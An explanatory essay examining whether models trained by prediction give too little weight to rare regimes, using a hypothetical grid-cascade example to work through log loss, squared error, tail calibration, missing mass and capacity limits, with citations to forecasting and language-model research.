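# Do models trained to predict give too little weight to rare regimes?

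## What the question means

Predictive learning is the training of a model to predict withheld or future data, such as the next word of a text, the next frame of a video or tomorrow's weather. Large language models, many video generators and the newer weather models learn this way, and people who forecast or plan increasingly rely on them. Records of the past consist mostly of ordinary days, which raises the concern that rare but consequential patterns of behaviour, such as a power grid failure, record heat or the turning point of an epidemic, have less weight in what a model has learned than they have in the world. "Weight" can mean at least four things, and the answer depends a good deal on which is meant.

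### Learning by prediction

The procedure is simple to state. Take a stretch of recorded history, hide what came next, and have the model give a probability to every possible continuation. Then look up what did come next, and adjust the model's parameters so as to raise the probability of that continuation. Repeat this over the whole dataset. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the goal as choosing the parameters that maximise

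Σ log p(next observation | history, current action),

where the sum runs over every recorded step. For a language model the observations are tokens (words or pieces of words) and the action drops out. Other models commit to a single guess, say one temperature for each point on the map, and training then shrinks the distance between the guess and the outcome. Either way each recorded moment enters the sum on the same terms, whether it was dull or disastrous.

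A predictive model's world model is what it learns in training about how states of an environment follow one another. The term has no settled meaning. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that people use it for transition models built for planning, for video generators that don't represent actions, and for language models. Zhu defines it broadly, as a learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and so supports understanding, prediction or decisions. The broad sense is more useful here because a rare pattern can be missing from any of these systems.

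A world model may be explicit or implicit. An explicit one is a learned simulator that takes a starting state and a series of actions and generates a future, called a rollout, one step at a time. An implicit one has no separate simulator to run, and the knowledge sits in the model's internal representations, as *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, by Vafa, Chen and colleagues, illustrates the implicit kind with street directions. Suppose a model is trained on turn-by-turn sequences from taxi rides in a city to predict the next turn. If it always identified exactly which turns were possible next, it would contain a street map, even though nobody had given it one.

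A model's average accuracy is a poor guide to what it has learned about rare cases, even when that average is nearly perfect. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of Connect-4, in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 disks tall, a model that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, still names a legal move in more than 99% of positions. It can name an illegal move only in the few positions where a column is full.

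### Long tails and regimes

Unusual cases matter more because there are many kinds of them. Much of the data that models train on has a long tail, with a few common patterns and very many rare ones. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the distribution of information in web text as roughly Zipfian, which means that the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to 1/i. Under this distribution, with 50,000 kinds of item, the ten most common account for about a quarter of all occurrences, and the rarer half for about 6%. In a sample of 50,000 examples, a kind from the middle of the ranking has an expected count below 0.2, so the sample most likely does not contain it.

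The same is true of images. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) models a class such as "bird" as a mixture of subpopulations, such as one species in foliage and another against the sky. The frequencies of these subpopulations have a long tail, so a dataset will contain some of them exactly once and miss others entirely. For language, *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) gives the example of a sentence about a park pond brimming with Diet Coke. This sentence and countless other perfectly good ones have probably never occurred in any sample of English. Each has almost no probability, but together they have a great deal.

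A regime is a stretch of behaviour with its own pattern, such as normal grid operation or a cascading failure. Some rare items, such as an obscure author's date of birth, are not regimes, and a model that gets one wrong may be right about everything else. But when a grid passes from normal operation into a cascade, the pattern of what comes next changes for a while, so a model that misses the switch can be wrong about the whole stretch that follows.

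### A grid that fails one hour in a thousand

Power grids offer an example that is easy to follow. A cascade typically starts when a single component fails, such as a transmission line, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (2025). The line's power then shifts to other lines, a process that *A study of cascading failures in real and synthetic power grid topologies* (2016) simulates. If the extra flow overloads one of them, that line fails too and its flow shifts again. How far the cascade spreads depends on how much spare capacity the lines had at the start. *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) cites earlier work suggesting a critical level of loading, at which the probability of a blackout of size k falls only in proportion to k^(−α), for some positive constant α. This decline is slow enough that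 very large blackouts remain a real possibility.

Now take a heavily loaded grid in which one hour in 1,000 ends in a cascading failure and the rest end normally. (The figure is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic easy.) At the start of each hour a model receives the grid's readings and predicts how the hour will go. Assume also that nothing in the readings tells the bad hours from the good ones, so that 0.001 is the correct probability of a cascade every time. The correct forecast is then a mixture,

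P(course of the hour) = 0.999 × N(course) + 0.001 × C(course),

where N gives the probabilities of the ways a normal hour can unfold and C does the same for a cascade. A trained model has its own weight q in place of 0.001, and its own versions of N and C.

*Frequency error* is an error in q. A model that puts the cascade at 1 in 10,000 literally underweights it, and one that puts it at 1 in 100 overweights it. How much harm either error does is a separate question. The same model may still be excellent on C, so that when it is started from a failed line it produces a faithful cascade, step by step. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) make this point about traffic in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*. Given the same driving history, a pedestrian may wait, cross after the car has passed, or step into its path, and a video generator can render the rare crossing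 without assigning it a reliable probability.

*Dynamics error* is an error in C. A model could have q exactly right but produce cascades that always stop after the second line fails, when real ones black out a region. It would pass any calibration test that only compares how often cascades happen with how often the model predicts them, but an operator who used its rollouts to plan the recovery would prepare for the wrong event.

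*Omission* concerns the model's output. Suppose q and C are both perfect, and the operator generates 100 rollouts of the coming hour. The chance that none of them contains a cascade is 0.999^100, or about 90%. If the operator asks only whether a cascade or a normal hour is more likely, the answer is "normal" every time, even though the underlying probabilities are correct. An average can also hide the cascade. If a cascade cuts off 60% of demand, the mean forecast is a grid that meets 99.94% of demand, which describes neither kind of hour. Conversely, an engineer who begins every rollout with a well-chosen line failure will see many cascades, but can't infer anything about q from their number.

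*Indifference to stakes* is a property of the training loss, the quantity that training reduces. The loss weights an error by how often it occurs, not by how much harm it causes. In the grid example, removing one unit of error from each cascade improves the average loss by about as much as removing a thousandth of a unit from each normal hour, even though a cascade may leave millions of people without power. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, named the more general problem that training maximises the likelihood of one-step-ahead predictions, while the user wants good control. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, gives the example of a model of limited size that predicts images. It may fit the background pixels, because doing so reliably reduces the error, and neglect the small moving object on which control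 depends.

Yet with enough data and capacity, a model trained with a loss that ignores stakes could in principle get q, N and C right. Ignoring stakes starts to matter when some error is unavoidable. Weighting the loss by stakes can also introduce new errors. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) describes value-aware learning, which weights a model's errors by their effect on estimates of value. If this is done crudely in the grid, by counting each cascade hour 100 times, a model that matches the reweighted data will put the probability of a cascade at about 9%, some ninety times too high.

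### Rarity in the world and rarity in the data

The example has so far assumed that events appear in the record as often as they happen. This isn't true of text, because people leave the obvious unsaid and discuss the unusual at length. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) points out that likely events therefore turn up too rarely in writing and unlikely ones too often. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats a well-known illustration: news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may well be more common. A language model trained on grids only through newspapers would have data on many blackouts and very few ordinary days. If it matched the frequencies in that data, it would give the cascade far too high a probability.

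The opposite happens to a routine switching operation, which is rare in the data because nobody writes it up, although engineers carry it out every day. If a model handles it badly, the cause is how the data were collected, and a representative record would fix the problem. A representative record would not make the cascade any less rare, because it takes up only one hour in 1,000 of even a perfect log.

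Some regimes are missing from the record by chance. A log of 1,000 heavily loaded hours, for example, has a 37% chance of containing no cascade. Others are missing because they had never occurred. On 28 April 2025 the power systems of continental Spain and Portugal suffered a total blackout. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the page on which the association of European grid operators presents the official investigation, describes it as the first blackout in the continental system to involve a cascade of generator disconnections together with rising voltage. A model trained on all of that system's earlier data would have had no example of such a blackout, and a forecaster who estimated its probability from past frequency alone would have put it at zero.

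Counting can do slightly better than that. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) uses the Good–Turing estimate, which divides the number of items that occurred exactly once by the number of observations to estimate the probability that the next observation will be something new. The estimate doesn't indicate what the new thing will be. To predict that, a model needs structure. The paper adopts Kalai and Vempala's distinction between arbitrary and systematic facts. A model can learn an arbitrary fact, such as the year *The Shining* came out, only from data that contain it, whereas a systematic fact, such as which of two decimals is larger, follows from a rule. The course of a cascade looks closer to the systematic kind, since the physics that redistributes power after a line fails also holds on a quiet day. So a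 model might get the dynamics of an unrecorded failure roughly right. The failure's frequency is harder to predict, because it also depends on equipment, protection settings and operating practice.

### What evidence would count

Comparing a model's probabilities with the record is a weak test for rare regimes. The example grid averages ten cascades in 10,000 heavily loaded hours. Suppose a model puts the rate at half its true value, so that its forecasts imply five. Even at the true rate, about 7% of records that long would have five or fewer cascades by chance. So more than a year of uninterrupted heavy load would not be enough to firmly establish that the model's rate is wrong by a factor of two.

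Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so LeBrun and colleagues built an artificial language in which the probability of every sentence can be computed exactly. They trained a GPT-2-type language model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated that model as the language itself. They then trained new models on sentences drawn from it and, for each test sentence, subtracted the log of the true probability from the log of the probability under the new model. A negative result means the new model underestimated the sentence's probability. One limitation is that several of the new models had the same kind of architecture as the one that defined the language, which LeBrun and colleagues note should make the task easier than modelling real text.

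When the true frequencies are unknown, the next best option is to compare the learned model with a forecaster that does not learn from frequencies. In weather science, this can be a physics-based model, which computes the weather from the equations of the atmosphere. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models with such a model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. For power grids, SMC España's *La transición hacia las energías limpias en Europa podría aumentar el riesgo* (2026) describes a study in the journal *Joule* that used simulation to estimate Europe's blackout risk across billions of possible triggering events. The number of recorded blackouts does not limit such an estimate. These alternatives also rely on approximations, so when one disagrees with a learned model, observations are still needed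 to judge between them.

Those observations have to include the uneventful ones. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains what goes wrong when forecasts are scored only on the occasions when the extreme event happened. If only the hours that ended in a cascade count, the best forecaster of the grid is one who predicts a cascade every hour. Biegert and colleagues state this exactly for squared error. When the score covers only outcomes Y above a threshold t, the forecast that minimises it is the average of Y given that Y exceeds t, however unlikely Y is to exceed t. The score doesn't penalise false alarms unless it also includes the other 999 hours.

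## What prediction losses reward

Log loss, the loss behind next-token training, does count the other 999 hours. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what then happened. If a model puts the chance of a cascade at q every hour, each cascade costs −ln q and each normal hour costs −ln(1 − q). When the true probability is p, the average cost is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

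The slope of this curve is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). It is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the curve has a single lowest point at q = p. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) proves the two-outcome case in much the same way. The argument doesn't depend on the size of p, so the true probability is the best answer whether an event happens every other hour or once in a million hours.

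### Why rarity alone does no harm

One cascade can offset 999 normal hours in training because it produces a much larger correction. A neural network typically computes a score s and converts it into the probability of a cascade, q = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Training on log loss raises s in proportion to 1 − q after a cascade and lowers it in proportion to q after a normal hour. When q is 0.001, the one cascade raises the score by 0.999 units and the 999 normal hours lower it by 0.001 each, which also comes to 0.999, so q stays where it is. If q drifts down to 0.0001, the normal hours lower the score by only 0.1 in total, and the next cascade more than reverses that.

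Statisticians call a score with this kind of optimum a proper scoring rule. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) introduces the idea as a game in which a player announces probabilities, sees the outcome, and receives a penalty. The rule is proper if no other announcement gives a lower expected penalty than the player's own beliefs. It is strictly proper if every other announcement gives a higher one, as is the case with log loss.

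Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give the version that matters for a trained model, which has to forecast in many situations. Under a strictly proper rule, the average loss is lowest only if the model's forecast equals the true distribution in almost every situation, meaning that the exceptions together have probability zero in the data. The model's forecast for a grid state that the data could never contain therefore has no effect on its average loss.

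Log loss is lowest when a model predicts the true probabilities, so its minimum has no bias against rare events. But a model only reaches that minimum with unlimited data and enough capacity to represent those probabilities. With less of either, the weight it gives to rare events depends on how much the loss rises when its predictions are wrong.

### The cost of a wrong frequency

On the example grid, where p = 0.001, an average run of 1,000 hours contains one cascade. In that hour, a model that puts the probability of a cascade at 0.0001 has a loss ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, higher than a model that uses the true probability. (Nats are the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural.) In each of the 999 normal hours, its loss is about 0.0009 nats lower because it was slightly more confident that the hour would be normal, which adds up to 0.90 nats. Overall, its loss is 1.40 nats higher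 per 1,000 hours, or 0.0014 per prediction.

A model that gives the cascade a probability of 0.01 has a loss 2.30 nats lower on the cascade but 9.04 nats higher over the normal hours, a net increase of about 0.0067 nats per prediction.

In general, the average extra cost of stating q when the truth is p is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

When both probabilities are small, the second term is close to q − p. Putting in q = p/k and then q = kp gives the cost of being wrong by a factor k:

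- too low: p(ln k − 1 + 1/k)
- too high: p(k − 1 − ln k)

For k = 10 these come to 1.40p and 6.70p, very close to the exact figures. For large k, the loss from an estimate that is k times too low grows only like the logarithm of k, while the loss from one that is k times too high grows like k. A model that gives the cascade a probability of one in a million, a thousand times too low, loses 0.0059 nats per prediction, which is less than the loss for the model that was ten times too high.

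Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove an asymmetry in the same direction for the Poisson distribution, the standard model for the number of independent rare events in a period. Expected log loss is always higher when a forecast overstates a Poisson rate by some factor than when it understates the rate by the same factor. For Poisson counts, the two formulas above are exact, with the expected count in place of p. The order reverses when the two errors are the same distance from the true rate, so log loss does not favor low probabilities in general. If the true rate is 0.001, forecasts of 0.0001 and 0.0019 are equally far from it, but the lower forecast adds more than five times as much expected loss.

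Both formulas have p in front, so neither error raises the average loss much. Suppose even a perfect model loses 5 nats predicting the details of an hour. Its total average loss is then about 5.008 nats, and that of the model with the tenfold understatement is 5.009, a difference too small to notice on a training curve. Dynamics errors also have little effect on the average, since losing 3 extra nats on every cascade adds only 0.003.

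### Squared error and the average future

The argument so far needs a model that states probabilities. Many models give a single number instead, or a single map of numbers, and train on squared error. For a guess m and an outcome Y, the expected loss splits into two parts:

E(Y − m)² = Var(Y) + (m − E[Y])².

The model cannot reduce the variance. The other part is zero when m equals the mean, so the best forecast is the average of all the futures. For the example grid, where a cascade cuts off 60% of demand, that average is 99.94% of demand met. More data and a larger model only bring the forecast closer to that figure, even if the model learns a good deal about cascades during training.

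The loss also provides very little incentive to move even that far. A model that ignores cascades and always forecasts 100% is 0.06 percentage points from the best answer. The squared difference is 0.0036, compared with an unavoidable variance of about 3.6, so ignoring the regime raises the loss by about 0.1%. This increase scales with p², whereas under log loss the penalty for misestimating p by a given factor scales with p.

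*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) explains that in weather forecasting, small uncertainties about today grow into a wide range of possible outcomes next week. A model trained on squared error smooths over that range and flattens local peaks. The paper also points out that scoring only the extreme occasions makes even an ideal forecast of the average look too low. Suppose each day's temperature follows a bell curve with mean 41 °C and standard deviation 1 °C, so the best single forecast is 41 °C. On the days above 42 °C, the average temperature is about 42.5 °C, so the forecast is 1.5 degrees too low on average. On the days above 43 °C it is 2.4 degrees too low on average, and the shortfall keeps growing as the threshold rises.

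Squared error doesn't always hide the rare branch. If the outcome is coded as 1 for a cascade and 0 for a normal hour, its average is simply the probability of a cascade. Squared error on such an outcome is the Brier score, which is strictly proper. For quantities like wind speed, forecasters often use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and the other term is 1 if the actual outcome y was at most z and 0 if not. In effect it adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold. It too is strictly proper, so a model with unlimited data and capacity would learn the true distribution from it.

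However, the factor p² remains. Under the Brier score, putting the cascade at 0.0001 instead of 0.001 raises the expected loss by (0.0009)², less than one millionth. CRPS adds up squares of equally small numbers in the tail of a distribution.

A developer's choice of proper score therefore matters only when the model falls short of the optimum. Buchweitz and colleagues compare two forecasts of a quantity that follows a bell curve, one with twice the true variance and one with half. The wide forecast has the lower log loss, and the narrow one has the lower CRPS. The two forecasts differ greatly on rare events. An outcome at least three standard deviations above the mean has a true probability of about 1 in 740, but the wide forecast puts it at about 1 in 60 and the narrow one at about 1 in 90,000. Buchweitz and colleagues found the same tendency in real forecasts of Covid-19 deaths, where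 the teams with the widest distributions generally ranked at least as high under log loss as under CRPS.

### Predictive coding and precision

Prediction error is also central to an influential theory of the brain, reviewed in *Predictive Coding* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021). The theory holds that each layer of the cortex predicts the activity of the layer below and receives back only the prediction error. In 1999 Rao and Ballard used a small network built on this principle to explain why some neurons respond to a short bar but stop responding when the bar extends beyond the patch of the visual field they cover. In the network, the higher layer predicts that a bar will continue, so a long bar leaves no error to pass on. The neuron fires for a short bar because the prediction is wrong, which means the unusual input produces the larger signal.

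Karl Friston later gave the model a statistical footing. Under the assumption that all the uncertainty is Gaussian (bell-shaped), the quantity to minimise is

½ [ε₁²/σ₁² + ε₂²/σ₂² + ln 2πσ₁² + ln 2πσ₂²].

The error ε₁ is the gap between the sensory input and its prediction, and ε₂ is the gap between the current estimate of the world and the prior expectation. Each squared error is weighted by its precision, which is one over its variance. If the variances are fixed, the logarithms are constants and the loss reduces to weighted squared error, so the best prediction is again an average.

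If the model can also learn the variances, the expression becomes the log loss of a Gaussian forecast, and the model predicts a distribution instead of a single number. This forecast can still greatly understate the risk of a rare failure. The best-fitting Gaussian for the example grid has a mean of 99.94% of demand met and a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Under that Gaussian, the chance of losing at least a tenth of demand is less than one in ten million, but the true chance is one in 1,000. Log loss is minimized at the true distribution only if the model is able to forecast that distribution, and a Gaussian has only one peak, so it can't represent a separate outcome in which 40% of demand is met.

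Precision also controls what happens when something surprising comes in. Suppose a model expects a transmission line to run at 70% of its capacity, and the sensor reads 90%. With Gaussian uncertainty, the estimate should move by the error times

σ²(forecast) / (σ²(forecast) + σ²(sensor)).

This is the gain of a Kalman filter, a standard engineering tool, and *Uncertainty, epistemics and active inference* draws the same parallel. Suppose the forecast has a standard deviation of 5 points. If the sensor is poor, with a standard deviation of 20, the estimate moves from 70% to only 71%, because the filter treats most of the surprise as noise. If the sensor's standard deviation is 1, the estimate moves to 89%. The estimate also depends on the model's variance for the world. If the forecast's standard deviation is 20, as might suit a grid whose state can change quickly, the estimate moves to 80%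 even with the poor sensor.

Precision weighting thus discounts a surprising event when the model assigns high variance to the source reporting it, or low variance to changes in the world. It amplifies the event when a reliable source contradicts a sharp prediction. *Mastering uncertainty*, a paper on video games, describes a psychological version in which violated high-precision predictions produce strong errors, while people typically ignore errors on low-precision ones. The same weight also affects learning. In the equations Millidge and colleagues give, each change to the model's parameters is proportional to the error times its precision. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (2021) cites evidence that unexpected stimuli with large error signals can drive such learning in neural circuits.

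A prediction loss can give a rare regime a lot of weight or very little. The first overloaded line of a cascade may change the model a great deal, or hardly at all if its sensor has a history of glitches. The weight does not depend on harm in either case. If the variances are equal, a prediction error of 20 points counts the same on a line that feeds a hospital as on a spare line.

Some newer models predict in a latent space, meaning they predict an internal summary of the missing data rather than the data themselves. In the best-known design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), one network, the encoder, turns the next frame into a list of numbers, and another tries to predict that list. The model therefore doesn't have to predict every leaf on a tree. But the encoder is also trained, and it can lower the loss by leaving out whatever is hard to predict. If it gives a grid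 on the edge of a cascade the same summary as a normal one, the prediction can be perfect even though the summary omits the regime. Designers add safeguards against the extreme case, in which every input gets the same summary. A safeguard that only keeps the summaries varied would not necessarily protect a feature that matters in one hour out of 1,000.

### What no score can see in the far tail

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) show in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that no scoring function has its lowest expected score at the true value of features such as the largest possible outcome or the rate at which the probability of ever larger outcomes falls off. They also show that asking for the whole distribution instead does not solve the problem, even with a strictly proper score and unlimited data.

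The proof mixes the true distribution G with a distribution F that has a heavier tail, so that the ratio of F's tail probability to G's grows without limit. The forecast is the mixture λF + (1 − λ)G. However small λ is, F dominates far enough out, so the mixture has the wrong kind of tail. Yet as λ shrinks, the mixture's expected score approaches that of the true distribution under every proper scoring rule, so a forecast can score arbitrarily close to the best possible while being arbitrarily wrong about the tail.

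If a model mixes the true distribution with another one, giving the other a weight of λ, its average log loss rises by at most −ln(1 − λ), which is roughly λ when λ is small. Suppose the size of a blackout, in units of its average, exceeds x with probability e^(−x), and the model gives a weight of one in a million to a distribution in which that probability is 1/x for x ≥ 1. The model's average loss rises by at most about a millionth of a nat, but it overestimates the probability of a blackout more than 30 times the average size by a factor of over 300,000.

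That forecast errs on the side of too much danger. An error in the other direction can be just as cheap. Let the true probability of exceeding x fall as 1/x, and take a model that is exactly right up to the size that one hour in a million exceeds. Beyond it, the model's probability falls as 1/x². The extra log loss is 0.31 nats on the hours past that point, or 0.0000003 on average. For a blackout 100 times larger still, the model's probability is 100 times too low. (A real grid has a finite demand to lose, so the example can't run on for ever.)

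The truth is still the unique best answer under log loss, consistent with the earlier result, but the loss is almost flat around it in some directions. Scores can still be useful for rare events. Log loss can identify the probability that the example grid has a cascade at all, which is an ordinary probability. As Brehmer and Strokorb note, people who work with extremes often want a quantity less extreme than the limit of the tail, such as the level that an outcome has a 1% chance of exceeding, and suitable scores exist for that. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cautions that evaluating rare events can still take a large sample, even with a suitable score.

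### Training with the tail in mind

The flatness appears well before the far tail. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) trained models to forecast wind speed three days ahead at 124 British weather stations. They counted speeds above 12.5 metres per second, about one observation in 40, as extreme. They call a forecaster tail calibrated if speeds above the threshold occur as often as its forecasts imply and, when they do occur, are distributed as the forecasts imply. These conditions roughly correspond to having the right q for a regime and the right distribution of severity within it.

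They trained one type of neural network 100 times on CRPS, changing only the random elements of training. The 100 networks had nearly the same CRPS and good overall calibration, but their calibration in the tail ranged from reasonable to very poor. CRPS barely constrained the tail, so the result there depended on the random elements of training. A simpler linear model had a tail that was too light, and 100 runs of a more flexible generative model were all miscalibrated in the tail, so flexibility alone did not fix the problem.

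Wessel and colleagues then tried two additions to the loss: a direct penalty for tail miscalibration, and a version of CRPS that covers only thresholds above 12.5. The second puts extra weight on thresholds fixed in advance, so every calm day still counts against a forecast that gave too much probability to a storm. Counting extreme days more often would instead inflate their probability. The table gives the changes relative to training on plain CRPS, all at the same setting for the strength of the added term.

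| Model | Addition to the loss | Tail miscalibration | CRPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tail penalty | −65% | +4.8% |
| Linear | Weighted CRPS | −45% | +0.1% |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | −2% | +0.1% |
| Neural network | Weighted CRPS | −49% | +0.1% |
| Generative | Tail penalty | −57% | +1.0% |
| Generative | Weighted CRPS | −49% | +0.2% |

The weighted score seems the better choice, since it removed nearly half of the tail miscalibration in all three models while barely worsening CRPS. The direct penalty removed more in two of them but also worsened their calibration on ordinary days. In the linear model, overall miscalibration nearly tripled, though from a low starting point. This trade-off arises because the models and data are limited. If a model could represent the true distribution, that distribution would still minimize both altered losses. Wessel and colleagues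 also tested a penalty based on the severity of extremes but not their frequency, which made the severity forecasts look better but everything else much worse.

Developers who can't retrain a model can correct its forecasts afterwards. Shahroudi and Kull (2026), in *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold*, use separate data to adjust the probability of crossing a threshold and the distribution beyond it, then recombine the two. On eight standard datasets, with a threshold that about a tenth of outcomes exceeded, this cut average tail miscalibration from 17.4 to 13.6 percentage points. Training with the tail penalty alone gave 15.0, and combining the weighted CRPS with the later correction gave 12.9.

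The paper also includes an artificial case that shows why ordinary calibration checks can miss the problem. Two equally common groups of forecasts had opposite errors in the tail. The errors cancelled when the groups were pooled, so the forecasts passed the overall test perfectly and a standard recalibration method had nothing to correct.

None of these experiments tested events nearly as rare as one hour in 1,000. Wessel and colleagues would have preferred higher thresholds but had too few observations above them. In Shahroudi and Kull's simulations, the correction could make calibration worse when there were very few threshold crossings to learn from, unless they deliberately kept the correction small.

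## How limited data, capacity and training time affect rare patterns

A model needs unlimited data, enough capacity and enough training to reach the minimum of log loss. Real models fall short on all three. Each shortage affects rare patterns differently, and increasing data, capacity and training together removes only some of the resulting errors.

### Few examples

The simplest model of the example grid is a single number q, the chance of a cascade in any hour. The q that minimises log loss on past data is the fraction of recorded hours that ended in a cascade. In the 37% of 1,000-hour logs that contain no cascade, q is 0. Another 37% contain exactly one, which gives the correct q. The other 26% contain two or more, which makes q at least double the true chance. The average error over all possible logs is zero, but an operator has only one log, and the estimate from it is more likely to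 be too low than too high.

In 2001 Gary King and Langche Zeng, who studied rare political events such as wars, warned about a related bias in logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no events. Like a neural network, the method estimates a score from the readings, s = ln(q/(1 − q)). If the model has only a constant score to estimate from n hours, the average error in that score is approximately

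(p − ½) / (n p(1 − p)),

which is negative for any event with a probability below one half. The cause is the curve of the logarithm. When ten cascades are expected, a log with five lowers the score by 0.69, while a log with fifteen raises it by only 0.41.

For the example grid and a log of 10,000 hours, the formula gives −0.05, so the fitted odds are typically about 5% too low. This error is small compared with the chance variation between logs of that length, which is about 32%. Over its training log, a logistic regression with a constant term also predicts exactly as many cascades as the log contains. A shortage of data therefore doesn't make the model predict far too few cascades overall. With ten cascades and dozens of readings, it is more likely to be wrong about which hours are dangerous.

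### Facts that occur only once

Even a long log won't contain every kind of cascade. The missing mass of a dataset is the total probability of all the kinds of event that don't appear in it. The Good–Turing method estimates this as the share of observations whose kind appears exactly once. With n observations, the estimate is within roughly 1/√n of the true value, whatever the distribution.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses the missing mass, the total probability of outcomes absent from the training data, to explain why language models make things up. Take posts about who ate which sandwich at which restaurant, and suppose half of those in the training data report a lunch that no other post mentions. By the Good–Turing estimate, about half of all future posts will also report a new lunch. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match real frequencies,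 must therefore give about half of its probability to lunches it has never seen. Among these, false lunches vastly outnumber true ones, and the training data provides no way to distinguish them, so about half of the posts of this kind that the model generates will describe lunches that never took place.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a model trained only to predict text to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their theorem says that, with probability at least 99%,

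error rate ≥ (share of facts seen once) − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where w is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. A birthday has 364 wrong answers. With a billion examples the two middle terms add up to about one percentage point, so a calibrated model would be wrong at least 19% of the time. The bound is also close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is barely higher.

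Training on log loss tends to keep δ small because, whenever δ isn't zero, training can lower the loss with a simple change. The change is to multiply the probability of every answer that the model gives more than a certain probability by a common factor, then rescale all the probabilities so they sum to one. At a factor of 1, the slope of the loss with respect to the factor has magnitude δ.

Such a model gives the right total probability to new facts but very little to any particular true one. If a person's birthday never appeared in the data, the correct date gets a probability of 1/365. A model of the grid could similarly get the frequency right and the dynamics wrong. It could assign exactly the right probability to the next cascade being of an unrecorded kind, but spread that probability over courses that the real grid would never follow.

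The argument doesn't apply to every rare event. A yes-or-no question such as "Will there be a cascade?" has only one wrong answer, so the term 2/w equals 2 and the bound is uninformative. Kalai and Vempala's bound also requires false statements to outnumber true ones by a wide margin. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the bound becomes uninformative once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of statements it doesn't contain. Most importantly, the argument covers only arbitrary facts. For facts that follow from rules, such as sums, Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to err.

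### A model with limited room

A model may still get rule-governed cases wrong because it can't represent the rule. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. After "completely out of", its prediction can't depend on whether the sentence began with "she" or "he", so it can't reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind", however much text it trains on.

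A larger model might have room for any one pattern but not for all of them. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) define a model's capacity M as the number of bits of information it can hold about the data. They assume that training finds the model with the lowest average log loss for its capacity. Such a model has to use each bit where it lowers the loss most.

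Consider a fact that comes up with frequency f. Storing one more bit of it saves one bit of loss each time it comes up, or f bits per prediction on average. This saving stays the same until the model knows the whole fact. General text is different because it always contains something more to learn, with diminishing returns. Experiments suggest that a model that devotes m bits to it has a loss of about

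C + A·m^(−a),

where C, A and a are positive constants. The next bit then saves aA·m^(−a−1), which shrinks as m grows.

Suppose the last bit of capacity that a model devotes to general text lowers its average loss by one billionth of a bit per prediction. Storing a fact that comes up once in 100 million predictions saves ten times as much per bit of capacity, so the best model stores it. Storing a fact that comes up once in ten billion predictions saves only a tenth as much, so making room for it would raise the average loss, and the best model doesn't store any of it.

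The theorem makes this precise for a collection of equally common facts mixed into other text. Below a certain capacity, the best model's loss on the facts is the same as if it had never seen them. Above a second capacity, its loss on them is as low as it can be. The gap between the two is just the number of bits needed to store all the facts. When the loss on general text follows the formula above, the lowest frequency that a model of size M will learn is

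threshold frequency ∝ M^(−(a+1)).

The training loss doesn't account for the stakes of an error, and this affects what a model learns when its capacity is limited. If an obscure person's birthday and the warning signs of a blackout are equally common in the data, and learning either one reduces the loss by the same amount per bit of capacity, training gives neither priority.

### The biography experiments

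Gu and colleagues tested the theory with biographies of invented people. They gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and used templates to turn these facts into sentences with varied wording. They then trained models on a mixture of these biographies and educational web pages. They counted a fact as learned if the model completed a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" with exactly the right answer.

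The table gives the average results for a model with 70 million parameters, 320,000 biographies and 32 billion tokens of training text. Random guessing would score about 0.4%.

| Share of biographies in the training text | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
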